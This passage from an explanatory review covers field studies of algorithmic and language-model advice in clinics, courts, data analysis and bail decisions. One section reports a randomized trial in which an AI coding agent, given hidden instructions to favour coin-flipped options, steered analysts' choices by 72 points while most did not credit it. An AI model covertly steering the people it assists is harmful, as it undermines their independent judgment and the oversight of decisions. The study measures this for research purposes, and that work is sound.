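In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tracked which individual decisions changed after the advice. They studied 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. A community health worker examined each patient and wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. A language model then commented on the plan, and the worker could revise it. Next, a physician independently examined and treated the same patient. Neither of the worker's plans affected the patient's care, so the study measures decisions but not their effects on health.

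After seeing the advice, workers changed the tests for 33 percent of patients, the diagnosis for 41 percent and the prescriptions for 54 percent. A comparison between separate groups of patients could miss many of these changes. If the advice led workers to add a malaria test for ten patients and remove one for ten others, the testing rate would stay the same, but comparing each patient's plans before and after the advice would show 20 changes.

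The design cannot show that the advice caused every change. The study had no comparison group of workers who reconsidered their plans without advice, so some revisions may have come from the second look alone. Workers also knew they would get advice, which may have made them less careful with the first plan.

### Were the changes right?

The physician who had treated the patient rated both plans in random order, without knowing which was written after the advice. A software fault had disrupted the random order in the first weeks, so the ratings cover 450 later patients. The physicians found errors in 64 percent of the first plans, and the rate for revised plans was only 0.9 percentage points lower (standard error 1.6). Revised plans left out needed medication slightly less often but included more tests that the physicians considered unhelpful.

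Laboratory results provided a check independent of the physicians' opinions. A clinic normally learns whether someone has anaemia only if a health worker orders the test, which is another form of the selective labels problem. To reduce this problem, the researchers offered tests for three conditions to patients with relevant symptoms, even if nobody had ordered them. They limited the anaemia test to adults and the urine test to women and girls aged seven or older.

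| | Malaria | Urinary tract infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who had the condition | 15 | 15 | 49 |
| Of these, not tested under the first plan | 2 | 13 | 45 |
| Not tested under the revised plan | 3 | 12 | 44 |
| Not tested under the physician's plan | 6 | 12 | 45 |
| Tests for patients without the condition, first plan | 300 | 25 | 37 |
| Tests for patients without the condition, revised plan | 278 | 38 | 60 |
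| Tests for patients without the condition, physician's plan | 129 | 11 | 16 |

Patients without relevant symptoms count as not having the condition. The revised plans avoided some unnecessary malaria tests, but added unnecessary tests for the other two conditions and found almost no additional cases. Treatment errors for these conditions did not fall significantly either. The physicians would also have missed most cases of anaemia, so agreement with a physician does not prove that a plan was right.

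Workers were poor at separating good advice from bad. The model suggested 3.8 changes per patient. About 53 percent would have brought the worker's plan closer to the physician's, and 35 percent would have moved it further away. Workers followed 37 percent of the suggestions that would have brought the plan closer and 34 percent of those that would have moved it further away. Yet in 95 percent of cases, they said the advice had helped them provide better care.

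Academic physicians who read the notes judged the revisions more favourably than the physicians who had met the patients. The researchers gave them 59 cases, chosen because the treating physician had rated the first plan as especially harmful or had rated the two plans very differently. The academic reviewers found errors 16 percentage points less often in the revised plans than in the first plans, while the treating physicians saw no significant difference. Much of the disagreement concerned untreated high blood pressure. The academic reviewers may have understood its long-term dangers better, or the treating physicians may have known that the extra treatment was unlikely to work for that patient. The physicians who rated Penda's notes had not met the patients either, so their ratings may also be more favourable than a treating physician's would have been.

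### Would newer models give better results?

Both Kenyan studies used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The Nigerian study used a September 2024 version of OpenAI's o1-mini, according to its registry entry, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, 2025). Newer models are better than both, so the results are a poor guide to the quality of advice clinics could get now.

Incomplete notes would still limit a better model. To see how much they mattered in Nigeria, Abaluck and colleagues gave o1-mini the physician's description of each patient in place of the health worker's. Its advice on laboratory tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's. Poor notes therefore explain only part of the problem, and a stronger model might do better with the same information. Better advice could improve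 decisions even if workers remained poor at telling good suggestions from bad, because more of the suggestions they followed would be good.

### Why better decisions may not show up as better health

The Kenyan results for decisions and for health are compatible. Physicians found treatment errors in about 57 percent of Penda's visits without the tool, but only 2 percent of patients in the later trial had a treatment failure. Even if every failure resulted from an error, only about one error in 28 would have led to a failure. If the tool prevented 13 percent of errors, and these were no more dangerous than the rest, the failure rate would fall from 2.0 to about 1.75 percent. The trial had roughly a one-in-ten chance of detecting such a small change.

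Many patients in primary care recover regardless of what the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, gives this as a reason why better clinical reasoning may produce only small changes in outcomes. Hospital alerts concern much sicker patients, for whom a correct decision is more likely to matter within days.

A 14-day follow-up can also miss benefits that appear later. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR about a baby who seemed to have a cold. Njeri saw a yellow flag with advice to check the baby's heart, and heard a sound that led to the diagnosis of a heart defect. If Njeri had sent the baby home, the cold might have cleared up within two weeks, and the visit would have counted as a success.

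Some outcome measures can make good decisions look bad. In the 2025 study, 7.9 percent of patients who received inappropriate medication sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3 percent of those who received only appropriate medication. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were more likely to go elsewhere if they didn't get the medicine they felt they needed. An officer who rightly refuses an antibiotic for a cold may therefore see more patients return with the same symptoms, and the later trial could count these cases as treatment failures.

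## Courts and data analysis: drafts and advice from language models

In courts and research offices, a language model can summarize a case file, draft the reasons for a judgment or carry out most of a statistical analysis, and a person then edits and signs the result. Several of the designs used to study scores and recommendations do not work for this kind of output.

### What changes when the output is text

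A regression discontinuity requires a cutoff, which a draft doesn't have. An adherence rate requires a recommendation that the reviewer either follows or rejects, but a reviewer can keep half of a draft and rewrite the rest. Counting edited words doesn't help much, because an official can reverse the result with one word, by changing "the claim is allowed" to "the claim is not allowed", or rewrite three pages of background without changing the result. Researchers therefore have to record the decision itself, such as who won and how much money they received, in both the draft and the final version.

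The reviewer also helps to produce the advice. A judge who asks whether the evidence supports a conviction may get a different answer from one who asks for reasons to convict, even if both upload the same file. This makes it hard to say what the algorithm would have decided alone, because it gives no advice until someone prompts it.

Language models can give different advice on the same task. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) found in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* that AI analysts working on one dataset made different choices and reached different conclusions, much as independent human teams do.

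Model updates complicate studies of staggered rollouts, which rely on every office getting the same tool. If the supplier replaces the model halfway through, offices that start late begin with a different tool than early offices did. Researchers could then mistake the effect of the new model for the effect of experience. The Kenyan clinics' tool changed in this way during its first month.

Randomizing who gets access still works. It measures the effect of having the tool, including whatever people choose to ask it.

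### Pakistan: a chatbot for trial judges

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomized access to JudgeGPT, a chatbot they had built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. The experiment included 1,559 judges, about half of Pakistan's trial judges, in 118 district courts. When a judge asks a question, the software searches about 129,000 court opinions and statutes and gives the model the ten passages that match best. The answer has footnotes that the judge can open to check the sources.

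Every judge was offered a course of six lectures. One group's course taught judges to use JudgeGPT for research, summaries and drafting, and to verify its output. The other two groups took a general course on technology and law, and only one of those two groups got the chatbot.

| | JudgeGPT and targeted training | JudgeGPT and general course | General course only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 1,197 | 180 | 182 |
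| Logins, compared with the last group | +56 | +10 | |
| Prompts, compared with the last group | +212 | +25 | |

Many judges with targeted training got the tool months before those who took the general course, which inflates their login totals. But even when each group had had the tool for 40 weeks, judges with targeted training had logged in nearly 60 times on average, compared with about 20 times for the others.

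In a survey about three months after the course, 55 percent of the judges without JudgeGPT said they used generative AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. The share was 13 percentage points higher among judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training. The trial therefore compares a specialized tool with whatever tools judges could find for themselves.

Judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal rule, in nearly 60 percent of the prompts. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge asked the model to assess what the right decision was, supply the reasoning or write an order with little guidance. Targeted training led judges to use the model more for improving and summarizing text and less for open-ended legal questions, where a model is more likely to invent an answer.

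### Where the 6.3 percent comes from

Mehmood and colleagues report that the tool and targeted training raised the number of resolved cases by 6.3 percent in a typical district. This figure does not come from comparing the three groups, because the court records give totals for districts rather than judges and end in December 2024, before either of the general courses began.

The researchers instead studied the first judges who received JudgeGPT, a group of just under 500 who began their training in March 2024. A difference-in-differences analysis compares the change in resolved cases in districts with many of these judges to the change in districts with few. It implies that a district would resolve 9,239 more cases a year if every judge had the tool and training. In the median district, about a fifth of judges had both, which gives 1,848 more cases a year (9,239 × 0.20), or 6.3 percent of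 the average district's 29,201.

Districts where many judges got the tool first looked similar beforehand to districts where few did. But the number of these judges in a district was only partly random. Randomization decided which volunteers got the tool first, while the number of volunteers depended on local interest. If courts with more volunteers were also speeding up for other reasons, the estimate includes that improvement. The analysis adjusts for the number of sitting judges and vacancies, but not for the number of volunteers.

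The size of the effect is also surprising. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole 6.3 percent increase, and they had a typical share of the cases, each resolved about 32 percent more cases. These judges sent about five prompts a week on average. Judges in the trial reported deciding 115 cases a month, or about 27 a week, so five prompts would have had to produce eight or nine extra decisions. Some judges may have reused one good draft many times, but something other than the chatbot probably contributed.

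One possible explanation is the course itself. It came with a certificate from the judicial academy and a Swiss university, and the most engaged 1 percent of participants could win a trip to Zurich. The general course was meant to account for such influences, but nobody had taken it by the end of 2024. The district comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the chatbot, the training and the attention.

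### Quality, and who wins

Faster decisions could be worse, so Mehmood and colleagues looked at appeals within the district courts. In districts with more trained judges, appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1 percent, a change only weakly distinguishable from zero. Reversals by higher courts would be a better measure of error, but they take years to appear.

The researchers also collected opinions that judges had written before and after the training. Length and readability did not change detectably. A language model compared each judge's earlier and later opinions, without labels showing which was which, and rated the later one better in about 59 percent of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42 percent for judges without the chatbot. The difference is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. A language model may also favour prose that a similar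 model helped to write, although two Pakistani lawyers agreed with its choices 71 percent of the time and with each other 73 percent of the time. The opinions come from at most 259 judges, who submitted them as part of the course.

The main results don't show whether the chatbot changed who wins. The court records count resolved cases, and the checks for bias measure how opinions describe women and religion. Appeal rates can't show it either. If the chatbot led judges to rule for landlords more often, more tenants and fewer landlords would have a reason to appeal, and the total could stay the same. Researchers would need the result of each case, linked to whether the judge had been randomly given the tool.

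### Fortaleza: sorting rulings for clerks

Courts can also use text analysis to speed up the work that follows a decision. In Fortaleza, Brazil, clerks read each ruling and prepare the document that puts it into effect, such as a summons or an order to seize property. A tool called MIDAS groups rulings with similar wording, so a clerk can prepare ten summonses together instead of one at a time. It does not write rulings or suggest how judges should decide.

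In *AI and Judicial Productivity*, Pierri, Fontenele and Nunes (2026) tested MIDAS with 62 clerks between June and August 2025. The 37 clerks with the tool produced about 10 more documents a day than the 25 without it, an increase of 37 percent. The researchers also report that the time per document fell from about 16 minutes to 12. This looks like the same result in different units, since 27 documents at 16 minutes each and 37 at 12 minutes each both take a little over seven hours.

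The software randomly selected which rulings went to clerks without the tool, so both groups worked on similar material. But the clerks were not randomly assigned to the groups. If managers put faster clerks in the MIDAS group, those clerks would have produced more documents even without the tool. The analysis allows for differences in clerks' underlying speed but assumes those differences were unrelated to the group.

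Pierri and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound, because 22 of the 37 clerks used MIDAS for only part of their work. The estimate is a lower bound only if the two groups of clerks were equally fast to begin with. Randomly switching each clerk between MIDAS days and ordinary days would remove this problem, because each clerk would be compared with themselves.

The estimates measure speed, not errors. Pierri and colleagues argue that a bad grouping costs time but cannot affect anyone's rights, because the clerk remains in control. But a clerk who analyses a group once may overlook a ruling that doesn't belong in it, so someone could receive the wrong document. Checking a random sample of documents from both groups would show how often this happens.

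### Shenzhen: a 50 percent rise without a comparison

Judges in Shenzhen, China, handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than in 2024, according to the city's Intermediate People's Court. The court attributes the increase to an AI system that it built in 2024 and that now covers 85 procedures, from filing to document preparation. Zheng (2026) reports in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that dozens more Chinese cities will introduce the system.

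Judges handled 50 percent more cases, but the figures do not show that AI was the reason. People may have filed more lawsuits, or more of the simple lawsuits that take an hour. The court may have moved cases into a faster procedure or had fewer judges to share them. The tool also existed for part of 2024, so the earlier year is not a true baseline.

The court's statement contains part of a better comparison. Shenzhen's judges handled 261 more cases than the average for Guangdong, the surrounding province, which puts that average at 483. The reported figures don't include the provincial average for 2024. If it was 322, the provincial average also rose by 50 percent, and Shenzhen's increase matched the province's. If it was 480, Shenzhen's increase would need a local explanation, though not necessarily AI.

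Liu and Li (2024), in *How do judges use large language models?*, describe how Shenzhen's judges use the system. The judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises them into the final judgment. Liu and Li expect this order to last even as models improve, because judges remain accountable for the result.

In this arrangement, the draft matches the judge's view because the judge supplied that view, so the judge isn't reviewing a machine's decision. A high rate of agreement wouldn't show how much the model influenced the judge.

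The model could still affect the result by making a first impression harder to abandon. A judge who writes the reasons alone may discover that they don't support the decision. The judge loses this check when a model can write fluent reasons for either side. Liu and Li argue that this may amplify errors and biases by reinforcing what judges already believe, but their experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence. A larger test could ask judges for an initial decision, randomly assign them to receive reasons for that decision, reasons for both sides, or no draft, and count how many change their minds.

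### Advice chosen by a coin flip

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomized trial published by Anthropic in October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin varied the advice itself. They asked 50 professional analysts to study an advisory program for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it. The analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can write and run programs as well as answer questions.

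The task required four choices on which competent analysts could disagree. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- whether to compare farms with a difference-in-differences or by adjusting for their characteristics
- whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the program
- whether to give every farm equal weight or more weight to those that produce more

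A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way. Participants did not know about the coin flip.

Participants chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time across the four analytical choices. Like any adherence rate, this figure would be hard to interpret without randomization, because participants might have chosen those options anyway.

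The coin flip removes that weakness. Suppose 80 percent of analysts would choose difference-in-differences unaided. If the advice had no effect, analysts would match the agent 80 percent of the time when it recommended that method and 20 percent when it recommended the other. The average is 50 percent however popular either method is, so any agreement above that must come from the advice.

The effect of the advice is the share choosing an option when the agent favours it, minus the share choosing it when the agent favours the alternative. With 86 percent agreement whichever option the agent favours, the effect is 86 − 14, or 72 percentage points. If no participant chose an option because the agent advised against it, about 72 of every 100 choices would have changed if the agent had been assigned to favour the other option. The admissions experiment also randomized what officers saw, but a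 higher score raised the chance of admission by less than half a percentage point. Those officers had a detailed file and a score, while these analysts had an assistant that argued for its option and did much of the work.

Studies of over-reliance usually count how often people accept bad advice, which requires a known correct answer. Both options in this trial were defensible, but randomizing the advice also made it possible to measure deference without deciding which option was right.

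The agent's position on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the earlier choices shaped the estimate behind the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips alone correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. An agency that reviewed only the final recommendation could therefore miss most of the agent's influence.

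### What participants said about their choices

After the task, participants remembered most of their choices accurately, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer.

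Participants may still have been aware of the model's influence. Someone who finds an argument convincing may repeat it without saying where it came from, as people do with arguments from a textbook. Written reasons are therefore poor evidence of independent review. If an agency requires officials to explain each decision, their explanations could simply repeat the model's arguments.

Many participants had no position for the agent to change. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), an account on a German technology site, reports that the agent stated its preference before participants had taken a side in 77 percent of the choices. In 39 percent, participants neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. When they did hold a view and the agent contradicted it, they switched 60 percent of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. That result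 is based on relatively few choices because the agent often stated its preference first.

Neither research experience nor self-rated skill clearly reduced the effect in Anthropic's trial, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, though with 50 people only a large difference would have been visible. Expertise did seem to help in another study, Iqbal's *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), which describes 20 professionals who used an agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions, and experts more often slowed down to check the agent's work. The two findings are compatible because an expert can catch an invalid solution, but neither option in Anthropic's trial contained an error.

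The agent also improved the work. IT之家 reports that 55 percent of analyses done without it had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An employer could reasonably accept some deference in return for these gains. But deference is riskier when many people use the same model. When the agent was run without an assigned preference, it picked the same five options 91 percent of the time, so separate teams could reach the same conclusion and mistake it for independent confirmation.

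The trial probably overstates how much an ordinary assistant would influence people. The agent had instructions to argue for one side and rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and no real farms depended on the answer. A judge who has heard hundreds of similar cases may be harder to persuade. The trial also used a single task, and Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration is a bigger concern for the weaker results than for the 72-point effect, which is too large to be a product of flexible analysis.

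### Designs for live agencies

An agency could randomize advice in real cases if it limited the experiment to choices where it would accept either answer. For example, a benefits office might have applicants who qualify equally well for two kinds of support. After experienced staff confirmed that both were suitable, the software would randomly choose which one to propose in the draft, and the official would decide as usual. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point effect, the office would need about 390 cases in each group, or more if a few officials handled most of them.

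A model with a consistent preference already influences such cases, and all in the same direction, which weakens any objection from applicants that a coin flip influenced theirs. A stronger limitation is that the result would apply only to close calls, so it would not show whether officials catch plainly wrong drafts. The office could use the same experiment to test remedies that Herdagdelen and colleagues propose, by having some drafts give the best case for both options and others begin with a prompt for the official's view.

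An agency could also study model updates by switching offices to the new version in random order over several months and comparing the changes in their decisions. This would measure the effect of the new version relative to the old one, not the effect of having a tool at all. The agency would need to record which version produced each draft and keep its standard prompts and training unchanged until the last office had switched. For drafts that need no conversation, it could also run both versions on the same file and see where their proposed decisions differ. A chat is harder to replay because the official's second question depends on the first answer.

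An agency could study what reviewers add by generating each draft before a rota assigns it to an official. Officials would then receive comparable mixes of drafts, and their own prompts could not affect the drafts' quality. Suppose one official changes the proposed decision in 5 percent of cases and another in 20 percent. If higher courts reverse fewer of the second official's decisions, the extra changes may have been improvements. As with strict and lenient bail judges, this comparison would mislead if the second official also did something else differently, such as gathering more evidence. It would also need an outcome that the agency can see whichever way the official decides. Appeals provide one only if people are equally ready to appeal whether they win or lose.

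## Comparing the cases: why overall outcomes often stay the same

Most of the studies found that an algorithm changed decisions. Fewer found a clear change in what then happened to people.

| Case | Comparison | Design | Decision effect | Outcome effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail, 2011 | Score with recommendation vs score alone | Difference in discontinuities | Release without money bail up 5 to 6 points at the cutoff | Not measured separately |
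| Kentucky automatic release | Fixed rule vs judges with scores | Difference-in-differences | Money bail down 21 points | Missed court dates up 3.3 points |
| Virginia sentencing | With vs without tool | Regression discontinuity, difference-in-differences | Shorter sentences just below the cutoff, no clear change in the share incarcerated | No fall in reoffending |
| Mid-Atlantic bail | Judges with tool vs tool alone | Quasi-random assignment | Judges overrode 18% of recommendations | Misconduct 2.4 points higher under judges |
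| Dane County bail | With vs without tool | Randomized trial | Agreement up 5.6 points, same number of signature bonds | No significant change |
| Dane County bail | Commissioners vs tool alone | Best- and worst-case ranges | Tool stricter | More needless cash bail under the tool |
| Allegheny child protection | Black vs white families, before and after | Difference-in-differences | Gap in investigations down 3.3 points | Gap in removals down 1.7 points, just short of significance |
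| Colorado child protection | With vs without score | Randomized trial | Same share investigated, apparently different children | Injury visits down 29% |
| Swiss employment offices, 2005 | With vs without tool | Randomized trial | None found | None found |
| Fribourg employment offices | With vs without prediction | Randomized trial | More early meetings for people with short predictions | Faster job entry for them, unclear by 12 months |
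| Swedish employment offices | Caseworkers with tool vs tool alone | Quasi-random assignment | Caseworkers overrode 13.5% of recommendations | Employment 1.3 points lower among people left to search alone |
| Kaiser hospitals | With vs without alert program | Staggered rollout | No clear change in recorded treatment | Deaths down 16% among flagged patients |
| Stanford Hospital | Alert vs no alert | Regression discontinuity | Escalations down 10 points | No clear change in deaths |
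| US immigration detention | Tool with vs without release recommendations | Regression discontinuity in time | Releases down from about 10% to 5% | Not measured |
| Palliative care, 11 hospitals | Automatic vs manual order | Stepped-wedge trial | Consultations up from 17% to 44% | No change in length of stay |
| Kenyan clinics, later trial | With vs without language model | Randomized trial | Better-rated treatment plans | No significant change in treatment failure |
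| Nigerian clinics | Plans before vs after advice | Same patients, two plans | Prescriptions changed for 54% of patients | Not measured |
| Pakistani courts | More vs fewer judges with chatbot and training | Difference-in-differences | 6.3% more cases resolved | Who won not measured |
| Anthropic's analyst trial | Advice for one option vs the other | Randomized advice | Choices moved by 72 points | Not measured |

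### How a total can stay fixed while decisions move

Suppose a court hears 1,000 defendants, half with low risk scores and half with high ones. It then starts showing judges the scores.

| | Low scores (500 people) | High scores (500 people) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detained before the tool | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Detained after the tool | 160 | 340 | 500 |
| Change | −40 | +40 | 0 |

The detention rate is 50 percent in both periods, but at least 80 people received a different decision because of the tool.

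Detaining 40 people who would have been released, and releasing 40 who would have been detained, reduces misconduct only if the newly detained are riskier than the newly released. If 30 percent of the newly detained would have committed misconduct if released, and 15 percent of the newly released do so, the change prevents 12 cases and adds 6, a net fall of 6 per 1,000 defendants. If there were 100 cases per 1,000 before the tool, a trial would need about 38,000 defendants in each arm to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that fall.

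Breaking the total down by score would show the changes in this example, but it can miss others. In Colorado, the share of children investigated did not rise even among those with the highest scores. The evidence that teams chose different children came from what later happened to the children they did not investigate.

### Do changes in opposite directions explain it?

In Dane County, the printout moved some decisions towards cash bail and others away from it, and the best explanation for the unchanged bail totals is that these changes offset each other. In Utah, a similar rise in agreement between judges and the tool did change the total, because the judges had mostly been stricter than the tool.

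Virginia's unchanged incarceration rate fits the same explanation, because judges seem to have treated a missing recommendation as a warning. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports that a sentencing tool's recommendations shortened jail terms by an average of nearly a month. But total jail time may not have fallen, since people without a recommendation may have received longer terms.

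The same article reports that about 14 percent of people reoffended when judges followed a recommendation for an alternative punishment, compared with 26 percent when judges jailed them instead. Yi-Jen Ho, the study's lead author, takes this as evidence that the tool identifies people who can safely avoid jail. But judges chose whom to jail, and they may have jailed the people who looked most likely to reoffend.

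Offsetting changes cannot explain every case. When US immigration authorities removed release recommendations from their tool, it shifted decisions in only one direction, and releases fell by about half. In the Swiss trial of 2005, caseworkers seldom opened the predictions, so there were few changes to cancel out.

### Few cases close to the line

Advice has no effect on an official who would have made the same decision anyway. In a 2019 laboratory study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, people changed their predictions about defendants in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

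A changed decision may also have little effect on what happens next. Kentucky's 2011 law spared some people money bail, but most of them would probably have paid it and been released anyway. In Dane County, the researchers estimated that the bail decision affects the behaviour of only about 5 percent of arrested people.

Outcomes can differ more when the choice is between jail and release, as in the mid-Atlantic city. Judges there could have released the same number of people with about 20 fewer instances of misconduct per 1,000 defendants, so a court can have many cases in which a different decision would change the outcome.

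### Tools that people leave unused

Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, gave public defenders software that predicted the sentence a client would receive. The defenders had expressed strong interest beforehand, and in tests the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But the defenders used it so little that the researchers could not measure its effect on sentencing.

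Interviews and a prediction quiz suggested three reasons. Lawyers were reluctant to change how they worked for a benefit they doubted. Some distrusted the software because it lacked information they had, even though its predictions were better. Ethical questions about the algorithm's design also reduced trust. These reasons may not apply to judges who use risk scores, because the software predicted court decisions rather than defendants' behavior, and its users were advocates.

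Low use quickly makes an effect hard to detect. Suppose the software shortens sentences by 10 percent when a lawyer uses it, but lawyers use it in only one case in 20. The average sentence then falls by 0.5 percent. Because this is a twentieth of the full effect, a trial would need about 400 times as many cases to detect it as it would if lawyers used the software in every case.

*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes judges' resistance to a recidivism risk tool and criticizes earlier research for assuming that officials rely uncritically on predictions. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, judges in Pennsylvania ignored the tool's recommendations, most often because they found it unhelpful. Campaigners had persuaded the state's sentencing commission to remove parts of the tool, which may have made it less useful. These findings come from interviews, which can explain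 why judges ignored a tool but not measure how much it affected their sentences.

Nonuse does not explain the results in Dane County or Virginia, where the tools did change decisions.

### Effects that change with experience

Virginia's sentencing score had its clearest effect in its first two years, and a child protection score in the western United States had most of its effect in the first months. But influence does not always fade. Allegheny County's default kept narrowing the racial gap among high-scoring families, and Kenyan clinical officers resolved more red flags after colleagues began coaching them.

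Wang and Baiocchi show how later harm can cancel a tool's early benefit in a long-run result. If a tool raises the share of correct decisions by 4 percentage points at first, and growing fatigue or over-reliance then lowers it by 4 points, the global effect is zero. They suggest regular retraining for such a tool, or showing its advice only where it is most likely to help. If a tool instead does harm at first but helps later, people need practice with it before using it on real cases.

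A trial that randomizes the tool case by case can get the long-run effect wrong. Suppose a tool is right 80 percent of the time. Seeing its advice raises agreement with it by 5 percentage points at first, and using the tool in every case eventually adds another 20. For yes-or-no decisions, each extra point of agreement raises accuracy by 0.6 points, because the advice is right in 80 percent of cases and wrong in 20. Permanent use would improve accuracy by 25 × 0.6, or 15 points. But if the trial shows the tool in only half of cases, the later increase in agreement is 10 points instead of 20, and the measured gain in accuracy is 15 × 0.6, or 9 points.

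The trial instead overstates the tool's effect if bad advice makes people lose trust in it, because they see less bad advice in the trial than they would in permanent use. In Wang and Baiocchi's model, this overstatement is largest for a tool that is right 75 percent of the time. Losing trust in a less accurate tool does less harm, and people have fewer reasons to lose trust in a more accurate one.

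The Dane County trial randomized case by case, and its researchers acknowledged that their test for lingering effects of earlier printouts may have been too weak to detect them. The alternative is to randomize when each person starts and stops using the tool. In simulations of growing reliance, this measured the average effect more accurately than case-by-case randomization only with at least 175 decision-makers when reliance grew strongly, and about 3,700 when it grew weakly. A single court rarely has that many judges, so case-by-case randomization may still be its best option for measuring the average effect.

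### Other aims and too few places

Officials may understand a score and still not act on it because they have a goal that the score leaves out. Leniency towards young defendants in Virginia fits this explanation, as does the Swiss caseworkers' choice to put improving a client's situation ahead of a quick return to work. The explanation fits the mid-Atlantic city less well, because the law there directs judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues contrast that setting with sentencing and college admissions, where decision-makers may have several aims and their decisions cannot be judged by a single outcome.

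Officials may also have nowhere to send the people a tool identifies. *Judging Risk* found that 46 percent of the offenders who qualified for Virginia's score in 2016 counted as low risk and so were eligible for an alternative sentence. Judges had described the local alternatives as inadequate. In the palliative care trial, the default more than doubled consultations, but most patients still did not see a specialist.

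When the number of places is fixed, a tool can help only by changing who gets them. A prediction may therefore have little effect without extra capacity. Kaiser's alert program came with dedicated nurses, and deaths fell, although the study could not separate the nurses' effect from the score's. Swedish caseworkers placed more people in programs than their tool recommended, so a shortage of places does not explain why they departed from it.

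### Studies too small to detect an effect

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the Dane County trial "reasonably powered" and conclude from its null result that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. The interim data are evidence against a dramatic effect, but the trial could easily have failed to detect a useful one. Even if every decision the printout moved towards the recommendation had corrected a mistake, the error rate would have fallen only by about the margin of error.

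A small sample is a better explanation for the Kenyan trial's unclear result than for Virginia's unchanged incarceration rate. The Kenyan data are consistent with a substantial benefit, whereas Virginia's data make even a one-point fall in incarceration unlikely.

A small study can also exaggerate an effect. When the sample is small, only large estimates reach statistical significance, so significant results tend to be ones that chance has inflated. The Colorado result depends heavily on about 20 children, so it needs replicating as much as the null results do.

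### Why two bail studies seem to disagree

In the mid-Atlantic city, 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. In Dane County, the algorithm alone produced more needless cash bail than the commissioners did. The studies differ in several ways that affect this comparison:

| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 37,855 cases, 62 judges | 1,891 first arrests, few commissioners |
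| Hearing | Judge usually decides beforehand from a report | Prosecutor and defender speak |
| Choice studied | Release or jail | Signature bond or cash bail |
| Strictness of the algorithm | Set to match each judge's release rate | Set by the county's formula |
| Weight on needless restrictions | None needed, because release rates match | Chosen by the reader |
| Missing outcomes | Estimated from differences between judges | Best and worst cases |

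The tools' strictness probably explains much of the conflict, because Dane County's tool recommended cash bail much more often than commissioners required it.

The mid-Atlantic tool was slightly more lenient than the judges. Angelova and colleagues estimate what would have happened if the court had released everyone the tool recommended releasing, so their figures can also be put in Dane County's terms, by counting both kinds of error:

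| Per 1,000 defendants | Judges | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 828 | 845 |
| Released and committed misconduct | 132 | 117 |
| Detained but would not have committed misconduct | 157 | 125 |

The tool makes fewer errors of both kinds, so it does better no matter how much weight someone gives to needless detention. Matching the release rates therefore did not produce the city's result. The figures still depend on the estimate of how detained people would have behaved if released.

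The Dane County study used best and worst cases instead of such estimates, which is more cautious but made a finding in the tool's favour very unlikely. With the same approach, the mid-Atlantic study could have drawn almost no conclusion.

Dane County's tool may also have ranked people worse than commissioners did. Commissioners heard from lawyers on both sides, whereas prosecutors almost never attended the city's hearings and defenders contributed little. The city had also built its tool using data on local defendants and updated it several times. In addition, Wisconsin law at the time of the trial allowed cash bail only to secure a return to court, while the tool's recommendation also reflected the risk of new crimes. Some of the extra cash bail it recommended may therefore have been based on a risk that commissioners were not supposed to consider when setting cash bail.

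Researchers could test the rankings by relaxing the Dane County tool until it recommended cash bail as often as commissioners required it. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method can assess any such rule, but the range of possible answers might be too wide to be useful.

Another bail study suggests that neither judges nor algorithms make better decisions in every case. In a 2024 analysis that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, Rambachan estimates that at least 20 percent of judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's where those errors occurred improved results. Replacing all of their decisions improved results only for some ways of weighing the different errors.

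### What systematic reviews conclude

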